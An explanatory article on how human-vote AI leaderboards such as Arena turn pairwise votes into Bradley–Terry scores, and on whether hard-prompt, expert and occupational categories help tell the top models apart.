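# Hard prompts, coding arenas and expert voters: keeping human-vote leaderboards informative about the best AI models

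## How voting leaderboards rate models, and why the best ones end up close together

A voting leaderboard ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed language models, and picks the better one. The site's operator computes one score per model from many such choices. Arena, the best-known site of this kind, began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a competitor, SEAL Showdown, a ranking from the data-labelling company Scale AI that relies on unpaid voters in more than 100 countries.

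Votes of this sort easily distinguish a strong model from a weak one but are much less effective at distinguishing the strongest models from each other. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, 26 points separated first place from tenth, which means that voters would prefer the leader in about 54 of 100 comparisons with the tenth model. To address this, operators and researchers have tried counting only votes on difficult prompts, building fixed tests from such prompts, running separate arenas for coding and web development, and recruiting expert voters. Which problems each remedy can fix depends on how the leaderboard turns votes into scores.

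### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one comparison in which a voter sees two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and picks one, or calls a tie. If a tenant asks for a firm but polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, Arena selects two models and shows their letters side by side. The tenant can vote for one letter, keep chatting with both models until one seems better, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, ask for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because, they argue, a large crowd of strangers will not apply one marking scheme consistently, but each of them can say which of two answers is better. They also suggest no prompts, so that visitors bring the questions they really have.

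The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, so votes between two models that a visitor picked by name don't affect it. Arena also began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles in March 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and started counting the results in May. These battles include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder.

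Arena filters out some votes before it calculates ratings. In July 2025 the site, then called LMArena, tightened two of its filters. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), thinning out prompts that visitors submit repeatedly removes about 10% of votes, and filtering out prompts that try to get a model to reveal its identity, such as "What is your name?", removes less than 4%. Since September 2025 Arena has also excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary.

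### From votes to a score

A plain count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, avoids this. It gives each AI model a single strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

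Logistic regression fits the model by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The comparison between two AI models also draws on their battles against others. If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles and B beats C in 60 of 100, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and the fitted model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if A and C have never met.

Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which brings them into the range of Elo ratings in chess, and describes this as a "purely cosmetic transformation". The result is the arena score. Chess ratings use powers of ten where the formula above uses powers of e, and in that form the chance that the higher-scoring model wins is

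P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two arena scores. Three examples show how little a small gap amounts to:

| Gap in arena score | 10^(−gap/400) | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 0.961 | about 51% |
| 26 points | 0.861 | about 54% |
| 105 points | 0.546 | about 65% |

The formula covers only wins and losses, but Chiang and colleagues let the result of a battle take any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each model. A tie vote therefore pulls the two models' scores together, as two opposing votes would.

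### Intervals, ranks and style

Each score is estimated from a sample of votes, and a different sample would have given a slightly different number. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each score, a range that should contain the true value with high probability, usually 95%. Until July 2025 the site calculated these intervals by redrawing the votes at random many times and recomputing the scores each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same result with much less computation. In the same month LMArena began to give more weight to battles between models that seldom meet, which made the ranking fairer to new and retired models but also widened the intervals. Intervals shrink slowly, since halving the width takes four times as many votes. If two models battled only each other, it would take roughly 9,500 battles to distinguish a 7-point lead from no lead, about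 700 for a 26-point lead, and a few dozen for a 105-point lead. In practice the fit also uses each model's battles with everyone else, so these figures show how steeply the number of battles needed rises as the lead shrinks, but not how many votes a site must collect.

When models' intervals overlap, their order is uncertain. To show this, Arena settled in November 2025 on giving each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place in the list by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above its own lower end. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code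 behind the leaderboard, includes a typical case from 2025. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 1,074, with an interval from 1,067 to 1,082, and Grok 3 Preview scores 1,071, with an interval from 1,064 to 1,079. DeepSeek's model has the better raw rank, but the votes have not established which model is stronger.

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out, and the plain Bradley–Terry fit would count that preference as part of the model's strength. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes and removes it from the scores. Arena adds terms to the formula so that the chance of a win depends on a − b plus a coefficient times the difference in length, plus similar terms for differences in formatting. The fit estimates these coefficients and the models' strengths from the same votes. If longer answers win more often than the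 models' strengths can explain, the length coefficient accounts for the extra wins, and a wordy model loses part of its lead. The coefficients may differ between kinds of task. In August 2025 Arena returned its web-search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena came out of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley, and began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a graduation to independence. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena explained that it had outgrown the "LM", for "language model", because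 the site now also ranked image and video generators.

In mid-2026 the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. The text leaderboard of November 2026 is based on 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

Arena earns its money by selling evaluations, and the laboratories whose models it ranks are among the customers. The service started in September 2025. A funding announcement by LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations that use its evaluations. Annualised revenue had reached 100 million dollars by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). In October, investors valued the company at 3.1 billion dollars (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series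 B*, 2026). Laboratories can also test unreleased models on the site under code names.

LMArena has a clear conflict of interest. When it launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to keep the public leaderboard free. Outsiders can check part of this promise because the ranking code is open, so anyone can rerun it on the votes the company releases. But the company releases only some of its voting data, and for the rest, readers have to trust its selection and filtering.

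### How a scale without a maximum runs out of room

A multiple-choice test can no longer rank models once several of them score near 100%. Bradley–Terry scores have no such maximum, and the score of a model that won every battle would rise without end. A voting leaderboard can still lose headroom, meaning its remaining ability to show that a better model is better, because a model's advantage raises its score only in battles where that advantage changes how people vote.

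The rating scale has no maximum, but the mix of prompts and voters limits how far one model can lead another. Suppose one model is better than another, but the difference decides only one battle in ten. In the other nine, voters call a tie or choose as if at random. The better model then gets full credit for the one battle and half credit for the other nine, for a score of 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. However much its makers improved it, the lead would stay at 35 points unless the improvement decided more of the battles. If the difference decided half of all battles, the limit would rise to 75%, or about 190 points.

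Two models may score alike because they are about equally good, so a narrow gap does not prove that a leaderboard has run out of headroom. When it has, there are three likely causes.

A prompt may be too easy to separate the models. If someone asks how long to boil an egg and both models give the right time in a friendly sentence, the voter has no reason to prefer either. Chiang and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's smaller Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. An LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human voter, picked the better answer to each prompt. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. In arena points, those results would put the models about 585 points apart on the first topic and 23 on the second. The figures are rough because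 each topic had only 30 prompts, and both models are long out of date, but the difference between topics is far too large to be due to chance. Leaderboards can address this problem by counting only votes on difficult prompts. A fixed test built from difficult prompts also addresses it, without waiting for new votes.

In other battles, one answer is better but the voter can't tell. A student who asks for a proof that is beyond them, for example, may miss a false step in one answer, find both convincing, and pick the one that reads more smoothly. Chiang and colleagues also tested for such oversights. They gave graduate students at Berkeley a random sample of 160 past battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models and asked them to check the answers against outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while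 the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

They present these figures as evidence that the crowd's votes are of decent quality, which is true for models that far apart. But the crowd also understated the stronger model's lead. GPT-4 Turbo won 76% of the original votes against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 83% and 89% when the two experts judged, which widens the gap from about 200 points to somewhere between 270 and 370. The obvious response is to recruit expert voters. Arenas for coding and web development instead make the difference easier to see, because a fault that few voters would find in a page of code may show up as a button that does nothing when they click it.

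Lastly, people may vote for an answer for reasons other than its quality. Suppose a reader asks for a two-sentence summary of a lease. One model gives two accurate sentences. The other ignores the limit, adds headings and bold type, and compliments the reader. The reader notices the broken instruction but votes for the second answer because it looks nicer. Easy prompts and hidden errors mostly add noise, which pulls results towards 50%. A preference for style biases results in one direction, and more votes measure that bias more precisely without removing it. Factors outside the answers can also bias votes. In the battles that it inserted into ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the one the visitor had just been talking to had an advantage. It corrected for both with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry fit, as it does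 for style.

None of the four remedies addresses this last cause. Experts may care less about headings and compliments, though they have preferences of their own, and a fixed test with an LLM judge replaces the voters' preferences with the judge's. Filtering for difficulty can even make the problem worse. When a prompt is hard enough to separate two leading models, the voter who wrote it often cannot check the answers and has little to judge them by except length, layout and tone.

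## Testing whether a leaderboard tells top models apart

An operator who tries a remedy has to measure the leaderboard the same way before and after. The gaps between top models' scores can widen by chance, so it is more useful to count how many pairs of these models the votes reliably put in order, and to check whether that order matches a ranking the operator has reason to trust.

### Separability, agreement and the Brier score

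Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, defined three measures for this purpose to judge BenchBuilder, their system for turning arena prompts into a fixed test. The measures suit any ranking with confidence intervals.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It measures how clearly a leaderboard tells models apart, but not whether it ranks them correctly. For example, a leaderboard that rewarded long answers could separate every pair of models and still rank them in the wrong order.

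Agreement measures how closely the ranking matches a reference ranking. Li and colleagues used Arena's own leaderboard as the reference. A pair of models scores +1 if both rankings separate the two and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not separate them. The agreement score is the average over pairs.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, also takes account of how confident each prediction was. Redrawing the ranking's data at random many times and counting how often one model comes out ahead of another gives a predicted probability p for that order. The outcome o is 1 if the reference confirms the order and 0 if it does not. Over N pairs,

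Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect set of predictions scores 0, and answering "50%" for every pair scores 0.25.

Suppose a new leaderboard gives model A 1,500 points, B 1,490 and C 1,460, each with an interval of ±10. The reference separates all three and ranks them A, C, B.

| Pair | New leaderboard | Reference | Agreement | Predicted probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
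| A and B | A ahead, intervals overlap | A ahead | 0 | 92% for A | 0.01 |
| A and C | A ahead, separated | A ahead | +1 | almost 100% for A | 0.00 |
| B and C | B ahead, separated | C ahead | −1 | almost 100% for B | 1.00 |

Separability is fairly high at two out of three, or 67%, but agreement is 0 and the Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than calling every pair a toss-up. If the leaderboard had given B only a 60% chance of being better than C, the error on that pair would have been 0.36 and the Brier score 0.12.

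A high rank correlation can hide a test's failure to tell models apart. In 2024, MT-Bench, an older test of 80 two-part questions, had a rank correlation of 90% with Arena's leaderboard across 20 models. But it separated only 23% of the pairs of models, and for the rest its data could not rule out the opposite order.

Anyone who uses these measures should say which pairs they cover. Li and colleagues report 26.6% agreement for MT-Bench but only 22.6% separability. Agreement could not exceed separability if unsettled pairs counted as 0 in an average over all pairs, so the published figures probably average over only the pairs that the reference separates.

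The choice of models matters even more. Arena's separability in that comparison was 86%, but the 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama-2-70b-chat, and pairs that far apart raise the figure even when the top models are close together. The calculation should therefore cover only the top models. In the sample top ten that LMArena published with its ranking code, 17 of the 45 pairs, or 38%, have intervals that don't overlap. Nine of those 17 pairs include the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the other nine models, only 8 of 36 pairs do not overlap.

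Separability is also a strict standard. Two scores that each have an interval of ±10 must differ by more than 20 points before their intervals stop overlapping. A direct test of the difference would need a gap of only about 14 points, because the two scores are unlikely to both be wrong by the full 10 points in opposite directions. If the errors in LMArena's ten scores are independent, a direct test would distinguish 28 of the 45 pairs instead of 17. An operator can use either standard to compare a leaderboard before and after a change, as long as they use the same one both times.

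### How many votes settle a gap

The number of votes that a gap requires follows from the size of sampling error. Suppose two models meet in n decisive battles, meaning battles that don't end in a tie, and the stronger model wins each with probability P. The share of wins that the site observes has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n), which for closely matched models is about 0.5/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 0.98/√n. The votes settle the order if this interval excludes an even split, so P − 0.5 has to be larger than 0.98/√n. Solving for n gives

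n ≈ (0.98/(P − 0.5))²

A site that collects exactly this many votes has only an even chance of determining the order, because about half the time the observed share falls below P and the interval still includes an even split. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) sets a target of a 90% chance of detecting the lead, which requires n ≈ 2.63/(P − 0.5)², nearly three times as many votes.

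| Gap in arena score | P | Votes for an even chance of settling it | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% | 9,500 | 26,000 |
| 26 points | 53.7% | 690 | 1,900 |
| 105 points | 64.7% | 45 | 120 |

These numbers don't include ties. If a third of battles end in a tie, the site has to run three battles to get two decisive votes.

Lee applied the stricter formula to 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena's early data, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Six of the pairs had results within 10 percentage points of an even split, and a typical one of those six would have needed about 500 votes. Lee argues that when such a comparison finds no winner, the evaluators should report that they had too few votes, not that the models are equally good.

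To avoid this, Lee recommends estimating the lead with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before running a full evaluation. If one model wins 56% of a 50-vote pilot, the formula gives a required sample of 731 votes. But a pilot that small has an interval of about ±14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The pilot can rule out a very large lead, but the estimate of 731 votes is very unreliable.

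The formula also assumes that one value of P holds for all voters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share. If programmers prefer one model and translators prefer another, more votes will establish which model wins among the site's current visitors, but the order may reverse when the mix of visitors changes.

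### What a filter costs

A category leaderboard that counts only votes on difficult prompts has fewer votes, so its intervals are wider. If it keeps a share f of the decisive votes, its intervals are 1/√f times as wide as those of the full leaderboard. It therefore separates two models better than the full data only if it makes the gap between them more than 1/√f times as large.

| Share of votes kept | 1/√f | What a 26-point gap must grow to |
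|---|---|---|
| 48% | 1.4 | about 38 points |
| 33% | 1.7 | about 45 points |
| 5.5% | 4.3 | about 110 points |

The two lower rows are realistic. When Arena introduced its Expert category in November 2025, it reported that the new filter kept 5.5% of prompts, while the older Hard category kept about a third.

A category can greatly widen the gaps between models and still fail this test. Suppose the better of two models wins 65% of battles on expert prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and 55% of the rest. Its lead is about 108 points in the expert category and about 39 on the full leaderboard. Settling the order takes about 43 expert votes, but a site has to collect nearly 800 votes of all kinds to get them. The full leaderboard would settle the order with about 310 votes, because it also counts the non-expert votes, which are individually weaker evidence but far more numerous.

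A filter that keeps 5.5% of votes improves separation only if the better model's margin over an even split in the discarded battles is less than about a fifth of its margin in the kept ones. For a filter that keeps 48%, the limit is about two-fifths. A strict filter therefore makes sense when ordinary prompts reveal almost nothing about which model is better, as with the egg-boiling question. Lee reaches a similar conclusion from a more general proof. If all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of concentrating votes on some of them can do much better than sampling each type in proportion. Concentration helps when a few types hold most of the information, which Lee seldom found in the early arena data.

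The 1/√f test assumes that the category and the full leaderboard measure the same thing with different precision. It doesn't apply when the goal is to measure performance on hard work specifically. A hospital that wants a model to check drug interactions learns more from a wide interval around performance on difficult medical questions than from a narrow one around performance on all chat prompts. The test also means little when one model leads overall and the other leads on expert prompts, because there is no common gap to widen.

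Losing votes also matters less on a very large site. If two models 26 points apart have effectively 100,000 votes between them, keeping 5.5% leaves 5,500, enough to settle their order even if the gap doesn't widen.

### When a wide spread is only noise

A category can spread the top models' scores widely without telling the models apart. On 21 December 2025, first and tenth place in Arena's French category were 34 points apart, compared with 26 points on the full text leaderboard of November 2026. But the intervals of the ten French leaders all overlapped, so separability among them was zero. A Baidu model was first with 1,503 points, based on 179 votes, and its interval of ±47 allowed any rank from 1 to 38. A Google model with 425 votes was one point behind.

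When votes are few, scores spread out even if the models are equally strong, because each score has a larger random error. The confidence intervals of the top ten models on the French leaderboard averaged ±34 points, which implies a standard error of about 17. If ten equally strong models were measured with errors of that size, the highest and lowest scores would typically be more than 50 points apart. The errors also affect which models reach the top, since a model with few votes is more likely to score far above its real strength.

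Until November 2025, Arena made this problem worse by displaying only the best rank that a model's interval allowed. LMArena acknowledged that this gave high ranks to models with uncertain scores, such as newly added ones. In the French table, an OpenAI model with 121 votes was 38th by score, but its interval of ±56 was wide enough that it might have been the best. Under the old rule, Arena would have listed it as joint first with 26 others. The new display gives it a raw rank of 38 and a rank spread from 1 to 86.

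The November change also produced more ties, because two models' rank spreads can overlap even when their intervals are well apart. The lower end of the French leader's interval is 1,456, and the upper end of the 50th-place model's interval is 1,426, so the two are separable by definition. But their rank spreads, 1 to 38 and 13 to 86, overlap, so they are tied under Arena's rule. Anyone calculating separability should therefore use the intervals, not the ranks.

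Reweighting battles in July 2025 had already widened the intervals, and Arena warned that this would make more models tie, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images. These ties do not mean that the models had become more alike. An analyst comparing separability before and after July 2025 has to recompute both figures with the same method, which the open ranking code makes possible wherever the votes are public.

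### How few votes can decide the leader

Confidence intervals do not show whether the current order depends on a handful of particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's advantage, refitted the model and checked whether the order had changed. Refitting rules out false alarms, but the method can miss a smaller set that would also change the order, so its counts are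 upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed.

| Data | Judges | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text battles from Chatbot Arena | crowd | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Text battles from Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Battles about images | crowd | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Web development battles | crowd | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Web search battles | crowd | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
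| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-Bench | experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

In the crowd's text battles, removing two votes made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. One vote was on a request for help packaging Python code, and the other was on a request for C++ projects for a student's CV. In both, a GPT-4 model had lost to a much weaker one. Such upsets have an outsized effect because Bradley–Terry scores change most when a result is least expected.

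The result is less alarming than it sounds. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the text votes, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials, and in every trial on the other datasets. The percentages also look small because the samples are large. In a head-to-head contest of n votes, a lead that just passes the 95% test is about 1.96 × √n more wins than losses, and removing that many wins erases it. That is about 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. Two votes is far below that threshold, so it is sensible to treat the two GPT-4 models as tied. The ranks that Arena then derived from confidence intervals were only slightly more robust, since removing 29 votes was enough to change which models ranked first.

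MT-Bench's leader was much harder to change than the arenas' leaders. Its 58 human judges had expert-level knowledge and were mostly graduate students, and its questions were designed to tell models apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions both helped. Their data cannot separate the two, but the table suggests that the judges were not the main reason. With an LLM judge in place of the experts, changing the MT-Bench leader still required dropping 1.7% of the comparisons, while replacing the crowd with an LLM judge did little to make the text arena's leader harder to change.

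MT-Bench also had only six models, which makes a close rival at the top less likely. To test the effect of close rivals, Huang and colleagues deleted every text battle that involved the second-placed model. Changing the leader then took the removal of 38 votes instead of 2. When they deleted the battles of the second to fifth models, it took 63, or 0.1% of the original votes. Close competition therefore explains much of the fragility, though even without those models the text arena was still much less robust than MT-Bench.

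Another possible explanation comes from Lee, who found that results for the same pairs of models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the arena as on MT-Bench. Lee's figures don't support the paper's conclusion that carefully chosen questions widen the margins between models. The median margin over an even split was 32 percentage points in the arena and 28.5 on MT-Bench.

The number of removals needed depends on the analysis. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise on the same text battles and needed five removals, or three votes switched from one model to the other. For web development they needed 179 removals, whereas Huang and colleagues had needed 18. They also tried a stricter criterion, which counted a change in ranking only if the overtaking model's whole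 interval was above its rival's. Meeting it took 13 times as many vote changes on average, though several of the rankings still changed when they altered less than 5% of the votes.

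## Keeping only votes on difficult or expert-level prompts

An operator can filter for difficulty without collecting new votes. A language model labels the difficult prompts in the archive, and the operator then refits the Bradley–Terry model using only the battles on those prompts. Arena has published a leaderboard of this kind for hard prompts since May 2024 and another for expert prompts since November 2025. Both use votes from the same anonymous visitors who vote on other prompts.

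### How a prompt qualifies as hard

Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, set out seven criteria:

- Specificity: the prompt asks for a particular output.
- Domain knowledge: it draws on one or more specialised fields.
- Complexity: it has several parts, variables or levels of reasoning.
- Problem-solving: the model has to work something out.
- Creativity: the task takes some invention.
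- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct.
- Real-world application: the task has a practical use.

Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked more than a million prompts against this list. A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets, and prompts that score six or seven form the Hard Prompts category. About 20% of prompts qualified. Human votes still decide who wins the battles selected by these labels.

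| Prompt | Hardness score | Criteria it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 0 | all seven |
| "what is cake" | 1 | all except real-world application |
| Ten sentences that end with the word "apple" | 3 | domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, technical accuracy |
| A home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce in water, with exact amounts | 6 | creativity |
| A step-by-step solution of the integral of exp(−x²) | 6 | creativity |
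| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | 7 | none |

With a cut-off of six, a prompt can miss only one of the seven criteria. Three of the criteria are domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy, so every hard prompt has to meet at least two of those three. This rules out most creative writing, however demanding. For example, a request for the opening of a story about a man who travels back to the 1930s with an iPhone scored three. All four published examples with a score of six miss the creativity criterion.

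The score also depends on the kind of request, not on how often models get it wrong. The integral in the table is a standard textbook exercise. Two leading models will both solve it, giving the voter little reason to prefer either answer, but the prompt will still score six. A category defined this way can fill up with prompts that were hard for models in 2024 but are routine for models in 2026.

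The category's most striking early result was the fall of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. It was about level with GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, on the English leaderboard, but dropped well below it on hard English prompts. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the small model struggled with more complex requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also overtook the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these prompts.

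The filter still widens the gap between the same two models. In Arena's full text ranking of 22 November 2026, GPT-4-0314 is 307th and Llama-3-8B is 347th, 40 places apart. In the hard-prompts ranking from the same day, they are 297th and 356th, 59 places apart. But both models are now hundreds of places below the leaders. The 2024 result showed that the filter could separate a small model from a large one, which is much easier than separating two of the best models.

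### The top ten in November 2026

By 22 November 2026, the Hard Prompts category held 48% of all votes in the text arena. The leading models were no further apart in that category than on the full leaderboard.

| | All prompts | Hard Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 9,241,799 | 4,463,398 |
| First to second place | 7 points | 2 points |
| First to tenth place | 26 points | 25 points |
| First to fifteenth place | 34 points | 31 points |

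By the 1/√f rule, a filter that keeps 48% of the votes has to widen the gaps by about 44% to make up for the lost votes. That would mean gaps of about 38 points for the first ten models and 49 for the first fifteen, but both gaps shrank slightly.

This comparison is a little unfair to the filter, because tenth place belongs to a different model in each table. A fairer comparison follows the same models across both tables. The top ten models on the full leaderboard are 9.8 points apart there, on average across all 45 pairs, and 11.6 points apart on hard prompts. That is a 19% increase, but the rule requires 44%. The top ten on hard prompts are 9.8 points apart there and 10.9 on the full leaderboard, so for them the filter reduces the average gap. Each list makes the gaps look smaller in the table it came from, because it contains only models that did well there, but the filter fails the test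 with either list.

The rule assumes that 48% of the leading models' own votes are on hard prompts. The real share is probably higher, since these models are new and hard prompts have become more common. But the filter would have to keep about 71% of their votes for a 19% increase to offset the lost votes.

Some individual pairs do move apart. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder tie at 1,512 points on the full leaderboard, and Neon leads by 10 on hard prompts. Other pairs move closer together. Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, is 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on all prompts but only 2 points ahead on hard ones. The full leaderboard is roughly an average of the hard prompts and the rest, so the gap on the rest has to be larger:

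0.48 × 2 + 0.52 × gap ≈ 7, which gives a gap of about 12 points

By the same calculation, Carbon leads Claude Opus 4.7, the model in tenth place overall, by 22 points on hard prompts and about 30 points on the prompts that the filter discards. So the discarded prompts are not all like the egg-boiling question, and for the leader they are more informative than the hard ones. But the votes alone can't show whether Carbon's answers to the discarded prompts are more useful or merely more pleasant.

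Further down, the order changes considerably when only hard prompts are counted. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview is 96th on the full leaderboard and 142nd on hard prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 54th to 41st. Someone choosing a model for technical work should therefore look at the hard-prompt ranking, even though it is less precise. Scores cannot be compared between the two tables because each has its own arbitrary zero point. Carbon's 1,547 points on hard prompts and 1,527 overall do not mean that it does better on hard prompts.

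### Why nearly half the votes now count as hard

The hard share has more than doubled since 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 37% of prompts from April to July 2025 were hard. The 48% figure from November 2026 covers all votes since 2023, so the share among recent votes must be higher. Arena's text leaderboard had 4.72 million votes on 5 December 2025. If about a third of those were on hard prompts, then about 64% of the 4.5 million votes added over the following year were also on hard prompts.

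That estimate is rough, partly because the older figures are shares of prompts and the newest is a share of votes. After voting, visitors can ask follow-up questions and vote again, and in mid-2025 about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. A long session on one hard problem can therefore add several votes on hard prompts.

Some of the growth comes from visitors submitting a larger share of hard prompts. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, which explains how the site builds its categories, reports that this share had been rising since the launch in April 2023. It was higher during the school year, when students may have been bringing their homework.

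Arena's own choices have also raised the share. When it launched the category, it began removing some of the most common prompts, mostly greetings, which cut 8.6% of votes, nearly all of them on easy prompts. The battles it has inserted into ordinary chats since March 2026 also raise the share, because their prompts are harder and more often about code.

In 2025 LMArena also changed the model that labels prompts, replacing Llama-3-70B with the newer DeepSeek-V3. To compare the two, LMArena had four larger language models label a sample of prompts and counted a prompt as truly hard if at least two labelled it hard. The last column below is calculated from LMArena's accuracy figures and does not appear in its results. Those figures imply that 41% of the sample was hard by this standard.

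| Labeller | Share of its "hard" labels that the reference confirms | Share of truly hard prompts that it finds | Share of all prompts that it labels hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 77% | 49% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 60% | 31% |

In the same set, the new labeller finds about 1.2 times as many hard prompts as the old one. That would raise a 20% share to only 24%, well short of 37%. Most of the increase up to mid-2025 must therefore have another cause, probably a change in the prompts.

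There is no sign that Arena lowered the cut-off for hard prompts, which would also have made the category bigger. Its changelog, which goes back to July 2025, records no change to the cut-off or the labeller. It does record a change to the Coding category in October 2025, when Arena removed prompts that only looked like code and applied the new rule to old votes.

A change of labeller can matter far more than it did here. LMArena's figures imply that switching from Llama to DeepSeek halved the number of prompts that qualified for the instruction-following category, with no change in what visitors were asking. LMArena mainly attributed a sudden drop in that category's share to the switch, which suggests that older prompts kept their old labels. An operator who replaces a labeller should relabel the whole archive with the new one, because otherwise old and new models will be rated on prompts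 that met different standards.

As the share of hard prompts grows, the hard-prompt category also adds less information beyond the full leaderboard. If 64% of new votes are on hard prompts, the full leaderboard already mostly ranks models on hard prompts, and the filter removes votes without much changing what is measured.

### Arena Expert and the occupational categories

On 5 November 2025 Arena introduced Arena Expert, a stricter category that kept only 5.5% of prompts. Arena says the category selects prompts by depth of reasoning and specificity, and separates models more sharply than the Hard category does.

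Arena infers expertise from the text of the prompt, and none of its descriptions of expert prompts mentions a check of anyone's qualifications. The person who types the prompt also votes on the answers, so a student who pastes in a mathematical olympiad problem can cast a vote on an expert prompt, while a cardiologist who asks a short, plain question about a drug may not. Even so, a help page by Arena (2026) attributes these prompts to "expert contributors", and in December 2025 the company wrote of "expert users".

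The same announcement added eight occupational leaderboards:

- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematics
- legal and government
- medicine and healthcare

These labels also describe the prompt rather than the voter. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the battle belongs under legal and government even if no lawyer was involved. Scale Labs, a rival arena, instead takes each user's profession from the latest job title on their résumé, which gives at least some information about the voter.

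The software category is large enough to test on its own. On 22 November 2026, it included votes on 3.09 million battles, a third of Arena's total. To pass the test, it needed a gap of about 45 points between first and tenth place, but the gap was 18. Its top ten models were 7.2 points apart on average, compared with 12.2 points for the same ten on the full leaderboard.

The software ranking still helps someone choosing a model for programming. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked 11th and 15th in it, though neither was in the overall top fifteen. But the software ranking did not make the leaders easier to tell apart. They may really be closer in ability on software questions, or visitors may find it harder to judge which answer is better when they read code without running it.

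### A pair 5 points apart overall and 105 points apart on expert prompts

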